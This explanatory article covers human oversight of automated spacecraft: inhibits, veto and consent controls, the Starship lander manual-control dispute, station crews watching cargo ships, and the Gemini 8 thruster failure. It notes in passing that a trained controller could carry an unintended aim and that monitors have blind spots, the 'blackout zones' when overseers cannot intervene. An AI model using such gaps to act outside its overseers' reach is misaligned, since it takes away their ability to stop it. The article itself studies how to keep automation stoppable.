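NASA has a separate rulebook for missions beyond low Earth orbit, HEOMD-003, which it last revised in May 2024. It covers the lunar landers but not the Orion capsule or its rocket. The rulebook, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), repeats most of the clauses above almost word for word. However, the exception for the climb is no longer part of the manual-control rule and appears only in a note.

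The rulebook is much more specific about software that fails everywhere at once. Spacecraft often carry several identical computers that vote, so the working ones can outvote a broken one. But if they all run the same program and meet the same unexpected condition, such as a division by zero, they can all fail together. The only remedy may be to restart them, which can take longer than the failure takes to cause harm. Voting also can't correct an unintended aim in a trained controller copied onto three machines, since all three would share it.

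Bayt gives designers three options. They can build a different system that can take over, which is the preferred option. They can plan a repair, if there is time for one. Or they can accept the risk and justify it in writing, which may be the only choice in the rulebook's "blackout zones", phases of flight when the harm would come too soon for any remedy. A list of a craft's blackout zones would also show when its overseers cannot help, at least against this sort of failure.

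Another addition addresses the kind of failure that occurred with Nauka. It requires the crew's control over an uncrewed visitor to last beyond docking, until someone has made the visitor's guidance and control systems safe or taken them out of free-flying mode, and the joined craft are holding their attitude together. However, HEOMD-003, which contains this clearest rule against a repeat of the Nauka incident, does not apply to stations in low Earth orbit, where the incident happened.

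### Veto or consent

An overseer with a veto can stop the craft from acting, but the craft proceeds if the overseer does nothing. Designers can also require consent by adding an inhibit that prevents the engine from firing until a person removes it. If the overseer fails to respond, a veto system can allow a dangerous burn, while a consent system can prevent a necessary one.

Suppose that a craft attempts 1,000 burns in its working life, one of them is wrong, and the overseer is asleep or otherwise unable to respond 2 percent of the time. If the overseer can only veto burns, the wrong one has at least a 2 percent chance of going ahead, and probably a much higher one, since an overseer who is awake still has to notice it. If every burn needs the overseer's consent, the wrong one cannot go ahead while the overseer is asleep, but about 20 good burns will be late. These delays are a nuisance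 if each burn can wait for another orbit, but a delay to the braking burn above the Moon would kill the crew.

Requiring an overseer's consent is therefore the better choice when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for a docked or coasting craft. It is a good safeguard against runaway undocking, because staying at the station for an extra hour rarely hurts anyone. A veto suits landings and other phases when the craft has to keep acting to stay safe.

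NASA's rule for leaving the Moon nearly combines the two. Once the ascent has begun, the craft must be able to finish it without help from the crew or Earth, because acceleration might leave the astronauts unable to act. The crew may still override the craft. A designer could also require the crew's consent before ignition, and they would still not need to stay conscious to survive the ascent.

An alarm can help wake a sleeping overseer. HEOMD-003 requires that fault warnings reach the crew anywhere in the cabin, in time for them to respond. But a craft acting on false information may not detect a fault, and then no alarm will sound. Requiring the overseer's consent before every burn avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on the craft detecting a problem.

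Requiring the overseer's consent also has weaknesses. The overseer may approve a wrong burn because the display uses the same wrong data as the computer. Removing an inhibit also permits any burn, not just the one displayed. Once the valve is open or the circuit complete, faulty software could fire the engine for ten minutes instead of ten seconds, or with the craft pointing the wrong way. The inhibit should therefore reset automatically after a set time or a set amount of propellant, much as a propellant limit apparently ended the Soyuz MS-18 firing. An automatic reset would be dangerous during a burn that has to finish, so for those burns the overseer must again rely on a veto.

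### How many inhibits, and the wrong switch

An inhibit can fail by allowing a firing it should block, or by blocking one the crew need. Extra switches reduce one risk and increase the other, and the wiring determines which. Two switches in series in the ignition circuit must both close before the engine can fire, while either is enough if they are in parallel. The table assumes that the switches fail independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck closed and the same chance of being stuck open.

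| Arrangement | Chance of letting an unwanted firing through | Chance of blocking a needed firing |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, one after the other | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 |
| Two side by side | About 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
| Four: two pairs side by side, each pair one after the other | About 2 in a million | About 4 in a million |

Four switches make both failures rare, which justifies their weight on an engine the crew need to get home. But the figures no longer hold if the switches share a cable or a power supply, or if the flight computer can operate all of them. Some of the inhibits against runaway flight therefore have to be ones that only a person can remove.

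Operators can also make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong switch. Under clause 4.3.3, one accidental action by an operator must not cause a catastrophe. Operators include both the crew and controllers on Earth, and an analysis of likely human errors may show that the craft has to withstand two or more mistakes. Clause 4.3.4 requires that the craft still tolerate a mistake after any single system failure.

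Together these clauses imply at least two inhibits wherever an unordered burn would be catastrophic. Suppose the single failure is in the software, which is already sending a false command to fire. If there is only one inhibit and an overseer removes it by accident, the engine lights. With two inhibits, one is still in place after the slip, provided each needs its own action and no single button removes both.

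The same clauses apply to the stop control. Accidentally pressing the engine cutoff during a landing could be as deadly as a runaway, so the cutoff also needs a cover or a second action, though either will slow down an overseer in a real emergency. Bayt says designers should first try to prevent human error, then make it less likely and let the person correct it, and only then limit the damage. Automatically disabling the main-engine cutoff during a landing would prevent the error, but it would also let the flight computer control when its overseer may stop it. A mechanical cover that the crew close by hand before the descent gives most of the same protection and leaves the decision with them.

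### The dispute over the Starship lander

Since March 2026 there has been a public dispute over how much of this a real spacecraft needs. NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build landers that will carry two astronauts from lunar orbit to the Moon's south polar region and back. SpaceX's lander is a 52-metre-tall version of its Starship with the crew cabin at the top.

On March 10 NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published report IG-26-004 on the two contracts. *The Mars Tax*, a Space Review opinion piece critical of Starship, quotes the auditors as writing that NASA requires crews to be able to take manual control in every phase of flight. NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's approach to landing meets the intent of that rule. The auditors found that NASA's own record of the risk showed a "worsening trend".

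The critical design review made this more urgent, because changes after that point become slow and expensive. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes the auditors' warning that without an agreement by then, the design might "lock in automation as the only available landing method", or SpaceX might have to make late changes that delay the lander. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver. Under HEOMD-003, a waiver would need the endorsement of the head of NASA's exploration directorate and the agreement of the chiefs of safety, engineering and health and the director of the Johnson Space Center.

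SpaceX has had such a waiver before, for Crew Dragon. The Silicon Graybeard's blog post *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica account of the argument over that capsule's controls a decade earlier. SpaceX wanted only touchscreens, with few flight commands for the astronauts, while NASA wanted something like joysticks. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then working for SpaceX, helped arrange a compromise that let the crew fly by hand through the touchscreens. Public accounts don't make clear why Crew Dragon needed a waiver if its crew can fly it by hand. The waiver may cover only some phases of flight, or the kind of control.

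SpaceX does not appear to have published its reasons for the Starship design. According to the audit, as quoted in *NASA audit exposes gaps in Artemis lunar lander safety testing* (2026), the company has acknowledged the requirement and committed to meeting it. The dispute is therefore about what counts as manual control, and presumably about whether SpaceX's version lets the crew do more than choose among paths that the guidance software offers.

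The best argument for SpaceX is its flight record. Tribou reports in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* that Crew Dragon has made all its station dockings automatically. Greenwood (2026) describes in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* how a Starship returned from orbit on November 14, 2026, and settled between two mechanical arms on its launch tower. Few pilots could do that by hand. People near the top of a 52-metre lander would probably also have a poor view of the ground under its legs, and a clumsy correction close to the surface could tip it over.

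One argument for NASA's position is that Apollo crews used manual control on all six landings, as the auditors point out. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Apollo computer could not recognise boulders and newer landers can carry sensors that do. The terrain near the south pole is a better argument. Tribou describes rocks up to 65 feet (20 metres) across and slopes of 20 degrees there, while the lander may tilt by no more than 8 degrees if the crew are to work after landing. Both of Intuitive Machines' uncrewed landers tipped over after touchdown, and NASA has no way to rescue a crew if something goes wrong on the surface.

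The 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner also supports NASA's argument. The crew had manual control, which Tribou reports helped them cope with failed thrusters. Astronauts on a capsule approaching a station can usually back away and try again, whereas a lander in its last seconds of descent has to come down somewhere.

Crew Dragon is a poor precedent for a Starship waiver. As the auditors note, SpaceX had flown the cargo version of Dragon for years before it carried people, and Starship will have no comparable record at the Moon. The catch in November was at a prepared tower, and the booster from the same flight missed its own catch after its engines cut out early. The guidance system sensibly diverted the booster over the Gulf of Mexico, but a lander full of astronauts would not have that option. Automation may well land Starship better than a person would on most days. Manual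 control is for the other days, and nobody yet knows how common they will be.

A manual control is little use to a crew who have hardly practised with it. The Space Review reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2025 that delays to Starship could leave the astronauts too little time to train on its controls. China's crews have already practised in a simulator of their Lanyue lander, whose automatic touchdown they can override. jatan.space's *Moon Monday Issue 276* adds that their comments are being used in the lander's design.

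The dispute seems unresolved. In May, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* still described NASA and SpaceX as disagreeing. According to New Space Economy, NASA accepted the Inspector General's recommendation to study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons, its staff have helped design manual controls, and Starship's critical design review was set for August 2026. Neither NASA nor SpaceX appears to have said publicly whether the review took place or what was decided about manual control.

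NASA announced revised plans for both landers on October 23 without mentioning manual control. It has not yet certified either lander or chosen which will make the first landing, planned for 2028. SpaceX is to give two extra demonstrations of its crew cabin. Astronauts will dock with a Starship in Earth orbit in 2027, but CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that this Starship will have no cabin, so they won't be able to try its controls. Creech's *NASA'S Human Landing System* schedules the uncrewed test lander to launch by the end of 2027. If that flight shows the crew need a different kind of control, SpaceX will have a year at most to build it and train them on it before the end of 2028.

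## What overseers do on watch

A stop control is useful only if someone is watching the craft and knows when to use it. No space agency appears to have published a procedure for people guarding a ship against its own software, but astronauts on the International Space Station have done similar work since 2008. When an uncrewed cargo ship approaches the station under the control of its own computer, two astronauts compare its motion with written limits and can order it to stop or leave.

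They have one big advantage over an overseer, because they aren't aboard the ship they are watching and can send it away. An overseer on a runaway ship has to stop it and then cope with wherever it ends up. The checks before, during and after a manoeuvre are much the same in both cases.

### How station crews watch a cargo ship

Most published detail is about four ships. Europe's ATV, a 20-tonne craft that flew five times between 2008 and 2014, docked itself to the Russian end of the International Space Station. Japan's HTV and the American Cygnus and early Dragon fly to a point about 10 metres below the station, where an astronaut catches them with the robotic arm.

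*The International Space Station* (Dempsey, 2018), a NASA book about running the station, describes how the crew helps catch an arriving ship. Two astronauts work in the Cupola, a module with windows facing Earth, and start looking for the ship when it is about 1,000 metres away. They track its distance, speed and position relative to the station. The ship has to stay inside an approach corridor, a cone whose tip is at the ship's destination, so the permitted sideways error shrinks as the ship gets closer. If the cone's sides sloped at 5 degrees from the centre line, for example, a ship could be 26 metres off that line at a distance of 300 metres, but only 2.6 metres off at 30 metres.

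A ship that leaves the cone probably has a fault in its control system, so the crew order it to abort and fly away. For other breaches, they may tell it to hold its position or retreat to an earlier one. The two ground control teams agree on the exact criteria before the flight.

The main display draws the corridor over live video of the ship, so the astronaut at the controls doesn't have to look away from the video. It also shows the ship's distance, speed, attitude, operating mode and radio link status around the edges, according to Shull and Peek's *NASA Mission Operations Directorate Preparations for the COTS Visiting Vehicles*. Some of these readings come from the ship itself and could be wrong. The camera picture doesn't depend on the ship's computer, so a mismatch between the picture and the readings is itself a warning.

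The crew monitoring the ATV had no window facing the ship. *Astronaut's role in mission control*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), explains that they relied on an alignment target on the ship's nose and a camera with two zoom settings. ESA's *Doing what ATV does best* (2014) shows that during the last ATV docking, in August 2014, the astronaut Alexander Gerst checked the approach speed by holding a plastic ruler against the screen. At a fixed zoom, the image of a ship doubles in size when its distance halves, so two timed measurements are enough to estimate its speed.

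The ATV's control panel could send 16 commands, four of which interrupted the approach: HOLD, RETREAT, ESCAPE and ABORT. ESCAPE and ABORT both sent the ship away. The first three commands depended on the ship's main computers, but ABORT used separate software and hardware in case those computers had failed.

| Ship and distance | What the crew watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| ATV, from 40 to 50 km | Data from the ship | Order it to steer clear of the station |
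| ATV, from about 250 m | Video, for the last half hour | Report problems to the ground, which normally decides |
| ATV, inside 20 m | Video, corridor and speed, which falls to 7 cm per second at contact | Send it away themselves |
| HTV, from 1,000 m | Flashing lights, then from 500 m coloured lights that show its attitude | Order it to hold, retreat or abort |
| HTV, from 500 m to 10 m | Corridor, distance and a speed of 1 to 10 m per minute | The same |
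| HTV, Dragon and Cygnus, at 10 or 11 m | Whether the ship is holding steady | Catch it with the arm, or send it away |

No crew seems to have needed to send away one of these four ships. Crews have sent the commands in tests, and the first Cygnus broke off its approach automatically in September 2013. These flights are therefore good evidence that two people can follow a slow approach for a few hours, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a malfunction.

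### One approach, from start to capture

The first HTV reached the station on September 18, 2009, Japanese time. *NASA ready for Japan's HTV via Flight Readiness Review* (Bergin, 2009) describes a plan that called for 12 demonstrations of the ship's abilities, including aborts. The ship had to perform most of the demonstrations at a safe distance. Mission managers would then meet on the sixth day to decide whether it could approach.

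*H-II Transfer Vehicle Trajectory Planning* explains that the ship's software calculated the size and timing of each burn, but a controller on the ground had to send a "Go" command before the burn went ahead. The flight plan for the approach also had hold points, where the craft waited until a person let it continue. Controllers therefore had to consent repeatedly, while the crew had a veto.

The fourth HTV began its approach 5 kilometres behind the station and took about an hour to reach a point 500 metres directly below it, according to a Spaceflight Now timeline. There it was to switch from satellite navigation to a laser sensor that measures its distance from reflectors on the station, and start to climb.

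The first HTV arrived at its 300-metre hold point at 1:48 a.m., according to JAXA, Japan's space agency. It turned around there so that an abort burn would push it the right way, then waited for just over an hour. It left at 2:55 and reached the next hold point, 30 metres below the station, at 3:44, averaging about 5.5 metres per minute.

During this climb, the astronauts had primary responsibility for ordering an abort if Houston had lost its signal and the ship left the corridor. An abort would have changed the ship's speed by at least 1.2 metres per second, seven times its fastest approach speed. The resulting path had to stay outside a safety zone around the station for 24 hours without another burn.

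The HTV stopped at 30 metres for final checks and for permission to climb to 10 metres, where the crew had to confirm that it was staying inside a small zone within reach of the arm. The station switched to steering with its gyroscopes alone, so that none of its thrusters could fire and jolt the arm. A command then turned off the HTV's thrusters and started a 99-second clock for the capture. If the capture went wrong, the crew were to back the arm away and, in some cases, order the HTV to retreat. They caught it later that morning.

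### Before a burn

An overseer on a crewed ship would start with the plan, which should give the burn's ignition time, direction and length, and the name of whoever approved it. The overseer needs a copy that the flight computer can't alter. If the display shows a burn that isn't in that copy, the overseer leaves the inhibits in place until someone has explained the burn.

The plan also has to state what happens if the burn doesn't take place. The HTV's planners let controllers cancel only a few of its burns outright, because the ship would stay on a safe path for 24 hours without them. Cancelling any of the others would have required an abort burn. An overseer who refuses a burn without knowing which kind it is could leave the ship on a collision course.

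The overseer next checks the clock, because errors much smaller than Starliner's 11 hours can matter. The station moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second, so a ship whose clock is one second off will misplace the station by nearly 8 kilometres unless a direct measurement corrects it. The Cygnus that aborted in 2013 did so because a timing mismatch with the station upset its calculation of their relative position, as Dempsey describes. The overseer therefore needs a time signal from outside the craft, or at least a good clock not set from the flight computer.

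The overseer then checks the craft's position against a second source. HTV crews compared two distance readings, one from the ship's radio link with the station and one from its laser sensor. Far from any station, the second source might be a sighting of stars through a window or a position worked out on Earth. The computer's estimate also needs time to settle after each manoeuvre. Under NASA's *Crew Transportation Operations Standards* (2015), a flight plan should leave enough time for this before the computer plans and carries out the next burn, so the overseer has reason to suspect a burn that starts early, even without other signs of a fault.

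Overseers check the stop control last. When the first of Japan's new HTV-X cargo ships arrived in October 2025, the crew tested their command to halt it while it was still outside a 200-metre safety zone around the station, according to *Japan Delivers New Resupply Asset To International Space Station*. In a dress rehearsal in 2008, the crew ordered the first ATV to back off from 11 metres to 19 and then to leave.

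Overseers could test a propellant cutoff in a similar way, by closing and reopening the valve while the engine is off and watching the valve's position sensor. Each test wears the valve slightly and carries a small risk of jamming it shut, so if the crew need that engine to get home, the overseers may prefer to test only the circuit on most days.

### During a burn

Once the engine is running, the overseer compares what the craft does with limits written down beforehand. Suppose the plan is to fire for 60 seconds at half a metre per second squared, for a change in speed of 30 metres per second. The limits might be 63 seconds and 5 degrees of pointing error. A craft pointing 5 degrees off during that burn picks up 2.6 metres per second of sideways speed, which, leaving gravity aside, takes it more than 9 kilometres off course in an hour. The overseer can check the time with a stopwatch but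 needs a window or a separate instrument to check the pointing.

Written limits spare overseers from having to judge in the middle of a burn how much error is too much. They also make it harder to explain away a bad reading. But they cover only what the planners thought of, and limits that are too tight will stop good burns.

The overseer calls out any deviation aloud before it reaches the limit. NASA scripts a cargo ship's approach this way, including the calls that Shull and Peek say each party expects from the others, so a missing call is noticeable too. Calling out works best with a second person. A photograph in ESA's *Practicing crew monitoring operations for rendezvous and docking inside the ATV mock-up* (2008) shows Yuri Malenchenko and Peggy Whitson practising for the first ATV. He watches the video while she follows the procedure and the data on a laptop. For Starliner, NASA first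 wanted a single pilot to perform all the crew's actions, but later decided to train a co-pilot as well, drawing on lessons from airline cockpits.

When the craft crosses a limit, the overseer stops it without asking for permission. On the ATV, however, the crew's main job beyond 20 metres was to report the problem, because the ship was far enough away for controllers to make the better decision. Within 20 metres, the crew could send it away on their own judgement. At the final speed of 7 centimetres per second, the ship would cover that distance in just under five minutes, and explaining the problem over the radio would use some of that time.

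A ship's own burns need the same kind of limit, set in time or propellant instead of distance. The card must also give the correct response next to each limit, because that response changes with the phase of flight.

### After a burn, and at the end of a watch

Afterwards, the overseer first makes sure the engine really is off. A display may show only that the computer sent the command to stop. Steady tank pressure and an accelerometer reading of zero are better evidence. So are stars that stay still in the window, which also rule out a slow turn from a leaking thruster.

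The overseer then puts the inhibits back. This is easy to forget after a burn that went well, but each inhibit left off means one less barrier against the next false command. Finally, the overseer logs the actual times, the propellant used and anything odd. Small differences between the plan and the log may be the first sign of trouble, as DART's odd navigation data were.

At the end of the watch, the next overseer needs to know which inhibits are open, when the next burn is due, which limits have changed and what anyone has switched off or blocked by hand. The outgoing overseer stays responsible until the next overseer says aloud that they have the watch. Banning handovers during a burn and shortly before one would be sensible. For each new ship, NASA and its cargo companies run one of their joint rehearsals over several shifts so that the controllers can practise handovers.

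### Knowing what the automation will do next

An overseer needs to know what the software will do after each burn, as well as check the burn against a limit. Starliner's controllers assigned the flight activities officer to follow the automation. On earlier missions, that officer had drawn up the timelines for the crew and the ground.

Specialists in power or propulsion could each see the state of their own system. Dempsey and colleagues explain that a failure in one system could stall the whole flight. If a broken sensor never reported the condition a sequencer was waiting for, the sequencer would wait until a person told it to continue. The automation could also switch off the last working unit in a redundant set. The flight activities officers built tools to spot such problems in advance.

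The rehearsal in which Starliner prepared for re-entry too early shows why a person has to check what later commands will do before intervening. The controllers told the software to skip a step that made it wait for a certain event and then act. Skipping it also removed the wait, and because the later commands were set to follow immediately, the sequencer ran them until it reached another condition that had not yet been met.

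An overseer could make the same mistake with an engine burn. Blocking one suspicious step may cause several others to run, including a turn or the undocking that was meant to follow it. Pausing the whole sequence is usually safer, but it works only while the spacecraft can coast safely. When Starliner's controllers practised dodging space debris, one of their options was to put the capsule into a coasting mode until the danger had passed and then restart the automation, which worked out a new route to the station by itself.

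Overseers need a display that shows the current step, what it is waiting for and what comes next. At least one person on each watch should know the sequence of steps as well as the flight activities officer does. This is hard for a small crew, which must either train nearly everyone aboard to that standard or leave some watches without a specialist. A controller trained by reinforcement learning is even harder to follow, because it may have no list of steps to display.

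### How many people a watch takes

The number of people needed for a continuous watch is the number of watchers on duty times 24 hours, divided by the hours each person watches in a day. Eight hours is an ordinary shift. Four is more realistic if the work is mostly staring at a display, because attention fades on long watches. The table also includes 6.5 hours, the station's standard workday in 2009, according to Bergin's figures. The last two columns give the hours Orion's crew of four could cover.

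| Hours each person watches per day | People needed for one continuous watcher | People needed for two | Hours a day four people can cover with one watcher | Hours a day four people can cover with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| 6.5 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 8 |

Four people can therefore keep one watcher on duty around the clock, but only just. If each works 6.5 hours a day, keeping watch would fill their whole working day and leave no time for navigation, repairs or research. If each works eight hours, three can cover the watch, but the fourth would have to do everything else and replace anyone who fell ill. Four people could not keep two watchers on duty continuously on any of these schedules.

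The crew can have two people on watch during the most critical operations, which are undocking, docking, engine burns and re-entry. Each takes from minutes to a few hours. NASA planned the first HTV's final approach, capture and attachment to the station as a single crew day of 7.5 hours, an hour longer than usual. If delays threatened to push the day past 10 hours, the ship would stay on the end of the station's arm overnight. Two pairs working four hours each could cover the 7.5 hours with one handover, preferably at a hold point.

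Long coasts don't need two overseers on constant watch. A trip around the Moon and back takes about ten days, mostly with the engines off, and watching an idle engine all that time would be a poor use of two of the four crew members. It makes more sense to engage every inhibit that only a person can remove, set an alarm for any movement and let ground controllers keep watch while the crew sleep. Only one overseer needs to be awake for the 40 minutes behind the Moon, when ground controllers can't help.

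Ground controllers also cover the hours the station's crew can't. Kimiya Yui and Zena Cardman caught the first HTV-X with the arm, and controllers in Houston then used it to attach the ship to the station (collectSPACE, 2025). According to JAXA's *Successful berthing of the HTV-X1 to the International Space Station (ISS)* (2025), the capture and the attachment were about 19 hours apart, a gap much longer than any astronaut's workday.

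The Moon landers have even fewer people to keep watch, with two astronauts aboard. Both can watch the descent. On the surface, at four hours each, they could keep one person on watch for only eight hours a day, and they will have other work to do.

A crew bound for Mars couldn't hand the watch to the ground for anything urgent. Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, also expect such a crew to number four, and to take on much of the troubleshooting that a large control centre does today. Keeping one of the four on watch at all hours, with no days off for months, isn't a credible plan. Continuous watching is feasible for the active phases of a flight and perhaps for a short coast, but on a long coast the craft has to be safe with nobody watching.

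### Who may overrule an overseer

During a cargo ship's approach, authority is divided between the control centres. The company or agency that operates the ship keeps what NASA calls vehicle authority, meaning responsibility for how the ship is set up and how it performs. Mission authority passes to Houston once the ship is about 35 kilometres behind the station. From then on, Houston's flight director decides whether it may continue to each new phase, after consulting the ship's own mission director. (Moscow is in charge when the ship is Russian.)

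The astronauts aboard can still stop an approaching ship. Shull and Peek write that the crew have "the ultimate say during final approach and capture" of Dragon and Cygnus. The ATV could finish its approach only if both the astronauts and ground controllers agreed. The astronauts had to authorise the last few metres, and they could interrupt the approach at any moment if they thought they were in danger. The flight director in Toulouse could also interrupt it when the astronauts saw nothing wrong, because controllers had more data.

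If the crew and the ground disagree about whether to stop, the ship stops. This works because stopping a cargo ship does little harm. The first HTV carried enough propellant and battery power for three more attempts, 48 hours apart, so a false alarm would have caused a two-day delay. Stopping a routine burn in open space does similarly little harm, and nobody should be able to overrule an overseer's decision to stop while the burn is under way. Restarting is a separate decision and should require the agreement of both the overseer and whoever holds mission authority.

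Flight rules, which both control teams sign before the mission, settle most other disagreements in advance. They set out who has authority and what to do when particular things go wrong. For the ATV, the equivalent documents filled 14 volumes, according to Beskow, who worked on the ship's crew tasks and operations. They specified who did what, when and how, and what to do if something failed. Shull and Peek found that writing the rules for Dragon and Cygnus was useful in itself because it exposed disagreements while there was still time to resolve them.

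People can waive flight rules. Before the second ATV docked in February 2011, controllers in Toulouse lost a tool for independently checking the ship's burn calculations. Two flight rules depended on that check. SpaceRef reports that the teams discussed the problem and waived both rules because they judged the ship safe without the check and NASA had a tool that could do something similar. Later in the same approach, the crew's video display failed while the ship was waiting at a hold point. The ship stayed there about 15 minutes longer than planned, until Moscow had repaired the display.

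The waiver was probably reasonable, since there was a second tool. But it removed an independent check just when the ship was about to use the calculations. The rules for overseers should list the checks that nobody may waive during a flight, starting with a working stop control.

Burns that have to finish, such as the braking burn above the Moon, need a separate rule. It should allow a stop only when the craft crosses a listed limit, and should name one person aboard, most naturally the commander, who can order the burn to continue. Ground controllers can advise beforehand, but near Mars they can do no more, because an objection from Earth could arrive long after the engine had shut down.

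## Whether a person can act in time

An overseer with full authority to stop a burn cannot prevent harm that occurs before the burn stops. The overseer has to notice the motion, understand it well enough to choose a response, decide, and operate a control, and then the hardware has to respond. All of this must take less than the time to effect.

The total response time must include the hardware's delay because engines do not stop at once. After the second stage of the rocket that launched Gemini 8 shut down in March 1966, its fading thrust added about 5 metres per second to the capsule's speed, according to the crew's estimate in NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report, Gemini VIII* (1966).

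### The point of no return

For a craft in open space, the time to effect follows from two quantities: its delta-v, D, and the acceleration of the runaway burn, a. If the acceleration is constant, a burn lasting t seconds uses up at of the delta-v, and cancelling its speed uses another at. Both have to fit within D, so the crew must stop the runaway by

t = D/(2a).

The 20-minute limit for the craft near Mars came from the same rule.

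On a smaller craft with 300 metres per second of delta-v, the crew have 750 seconds, or twelve and a half minutes, to act if small thrusters accelerate it at 0.2 metres per second squared. They have 50 seconds if a main engine accelerates it at 3 metres per second squared, about a third of Earth's gravity, and 7.5 seconds at 20 metres per second squared, about what an escape engine produces. Each second of delay uses up delta-v equal to twice the acceleration, because the craft must also reverse the speed it gained. That is 0.4 metres per second in the first case and 40 in the last.

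The formula overstates the time available because it assumes the crew can finish with an empty tank. If they need 100 metres per second to get home, only 200 are available for the runaway and the braking, and the three limits fall to 500, 33 and 5 seconds. Cancelling the speed also leaves the craft far from where it started. In the gentlest case, under the original limit, it has travelled 56 kilometres by the time the engine stops, and it covers at least as much again while braking.

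The formula also ignores the mass the craft loses as it burns propellant. Under steady thrust, a lighter craft accelerates faster. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, this shortens the limits above by only 2 or 3 percent. The effect is larger for a craft with a larger share of propellant, and would cut the 20 minutes near Mars to about 18.

A crew may also have to act before gravity pulls the spacecraft into the atmosphere. At the end of the Gemini 8 flight, the capsule's braking rockets changed its speed by about 96 metres per second, and 22 minutes later it had fallen to 122 kilometres, where the atmosphere begins to affect a spacecraft's flight. A runaway burn of the same size and direction would leave a crew in low orbit about 22 minutes to cancel it, however much propellant they had left.

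Near another craft, the limit is usually much shorter. A craft that starts at rest covers a distance of ½at², so it reaches an object at distance d after √(2d/a) seconds.

| Acceleration | Point of no return in open space, with 300 m/s of delta-v | Time to hit an object 100 m away | Time to hit an object 10 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s² | 750 seconds | 32 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 m/s² | 50 seconds | 8 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
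| 20 m/s² | 7.5 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 1 second |

If an overseer cuts the engine just before contact, the craft still hits the object, only without thrust. To stop short, the craft must spend the second half of the distance braking, even if it can brake as hard as it accelerated and doesn't have to turn round first. This brings the overseer's deadline forward by nearly 30 percent. If a gently accelerating craft starts 10 metres from a station and would hit it in 10 seconds, the overseer has about 7 seconds to start the braking.

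A thruster that pushes off-centre can also do damage by spinning the craft faster and faster. The people aboard must then act while they can still see and reach their controls. The crew of Gemini 8 came close to losing that ability.

### Gemini 8

On March 16, 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked their Gemini capsule with an Agena, an uncrewed rocket stage that served as a target. About 27 minutes later, one of the capsule's small thrusters, number 8, began firing without a command. Because the thruster was designed to turn the capsule, the joined craft began to roll and yaw. Pushing in a straight line, a thruster with the 25 pounds (111 newtons) of thrust that NASA gives for number 8 would have needed well over an hour to change the speed of a capsule of just under four tonnes by 150 metres per second.

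They were on the night side of the Earth and had just passed out of range of the ground station in Madagascar. The cabin lights were up, so they could not see the horizon. Neither man felt the motion or heard the thruster. Scott happened to glance at the attitude indicator, a ball on the instrument panel, and saw that they were rolling. The first corrective action came 11.5 seconds after the thruster started. A couple of seconds later the roll rate reached about 15 degrees per second.

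A short circuit was keeping the capsule's thruster 8 on, although the attitude-control system's power switch was off. The crew blamed the Agena, and they had good reasons besides the position of that switch. In NASA's *Gemini VIII Technical Debriefing*, they explain that they already doubted whether controllers had loaded the right commands into the Agena, and that they expected it to make a turn within ten minutes. Armstrong then saw gas coming from the Agena's thrusters.

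Scott switched off the Agena's attitude control, which made no difference. Armstrong stopped the rotation several times, but it returned whenever he let go of the hand controller. After about two minutes the thruster stopped by itself. It stayed off for nearly five minutes while they looked for the cause, then started again.

Nothing in the cockpit showed which thrusters were firing. The capsule's propellant had fallen below 30 percent, which NASA points out was a sign that the fault might be in the Gemini. The crew switched the power to the control electronics off and on. They tried closing the thrusters' propellant valves, saw no effect and opened them again. Telemetry did not cover those valves, so it is unclear whether they failed to close or the crew reopened them too soon. The crew also tried shutting down the whole thruster system, which would probably have worked, but they stopped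 because they needed the other thrusters to hold the rotation down.

Nearly 15 minutes after the trouble began, the crew undocked to find out which of the two vehicles was at fault. The test was sound and gave an answer within seconds. But the Agena's mass had been slowing the spin, and without it the capsule's roll rate rose from 5 to 30 degrees per second in 17 seconds. Then the power to the control electronics went off, apparently by accident, and the hand controller stopped working. Armstrong kept moving it, and NASA concluded that the crew did not know it had failed.

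The roll peaked at 296 degrees per second, or nearly 50 turns a minute. The circuit breakers that could stop the thruster were on an overhead panel, and Scott recalled that vertigo and the force of the spin made the panel hard for either astronaut to see. They found they could read the breakers by keeping their heads against the headrests and turning them slightly. If they leaned forward and twisted round, as they normally would, they began to lose their sense of direction.

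The crew opened the breakers 17 minutes and 49 seconds after the thruster first fired. The thruster stopped, but the capsule kept spinning. The crew had already armed the separate re-entry thrusters but got no response, because the commands were going through the electronics that had lost power. They then switched to a direct mode that bypassed those electronics. The re-entry thrusters began to fire 48 seconds after the breakers opened, and the crew had the capsule steady about 25 minutes after the trouble began.

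The Gemini VIII crew could have stopped the faulty thruster much earlier if they had known which breaker to pull. According to the mission report, after steadying the capsule they tested the thrusters one at a time, found the fault by closing the breaker for number 8, and left that breaker open while they used other thrusters. This contradicts Smithsonian Magazine's *Gemini VIII's Near Disaster* (2021), which says the crew shut down the whole system because they could not turn off individual thrusters.

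The recovery used up propellant that the crew needed for re-entry, and mission rules required them to return at once. Accounts differ on how much they used. Smithsonian Magazine puts it at three-quarters. The mission report's summary of the recovery says that about 32 pounds (15 kilograms) remained, while Armstrong recalled hearing from the ground, shortly before the re-entry burn, that they had 15 pounds. The flight lasted less than 11 hours instead of three days. Scott lost his spacewalk, and the crew did only two of their ten experiments. They landed in a backup area in the western Pacific and spent about three hours in a heavy swell before a destroyer took them aboard.

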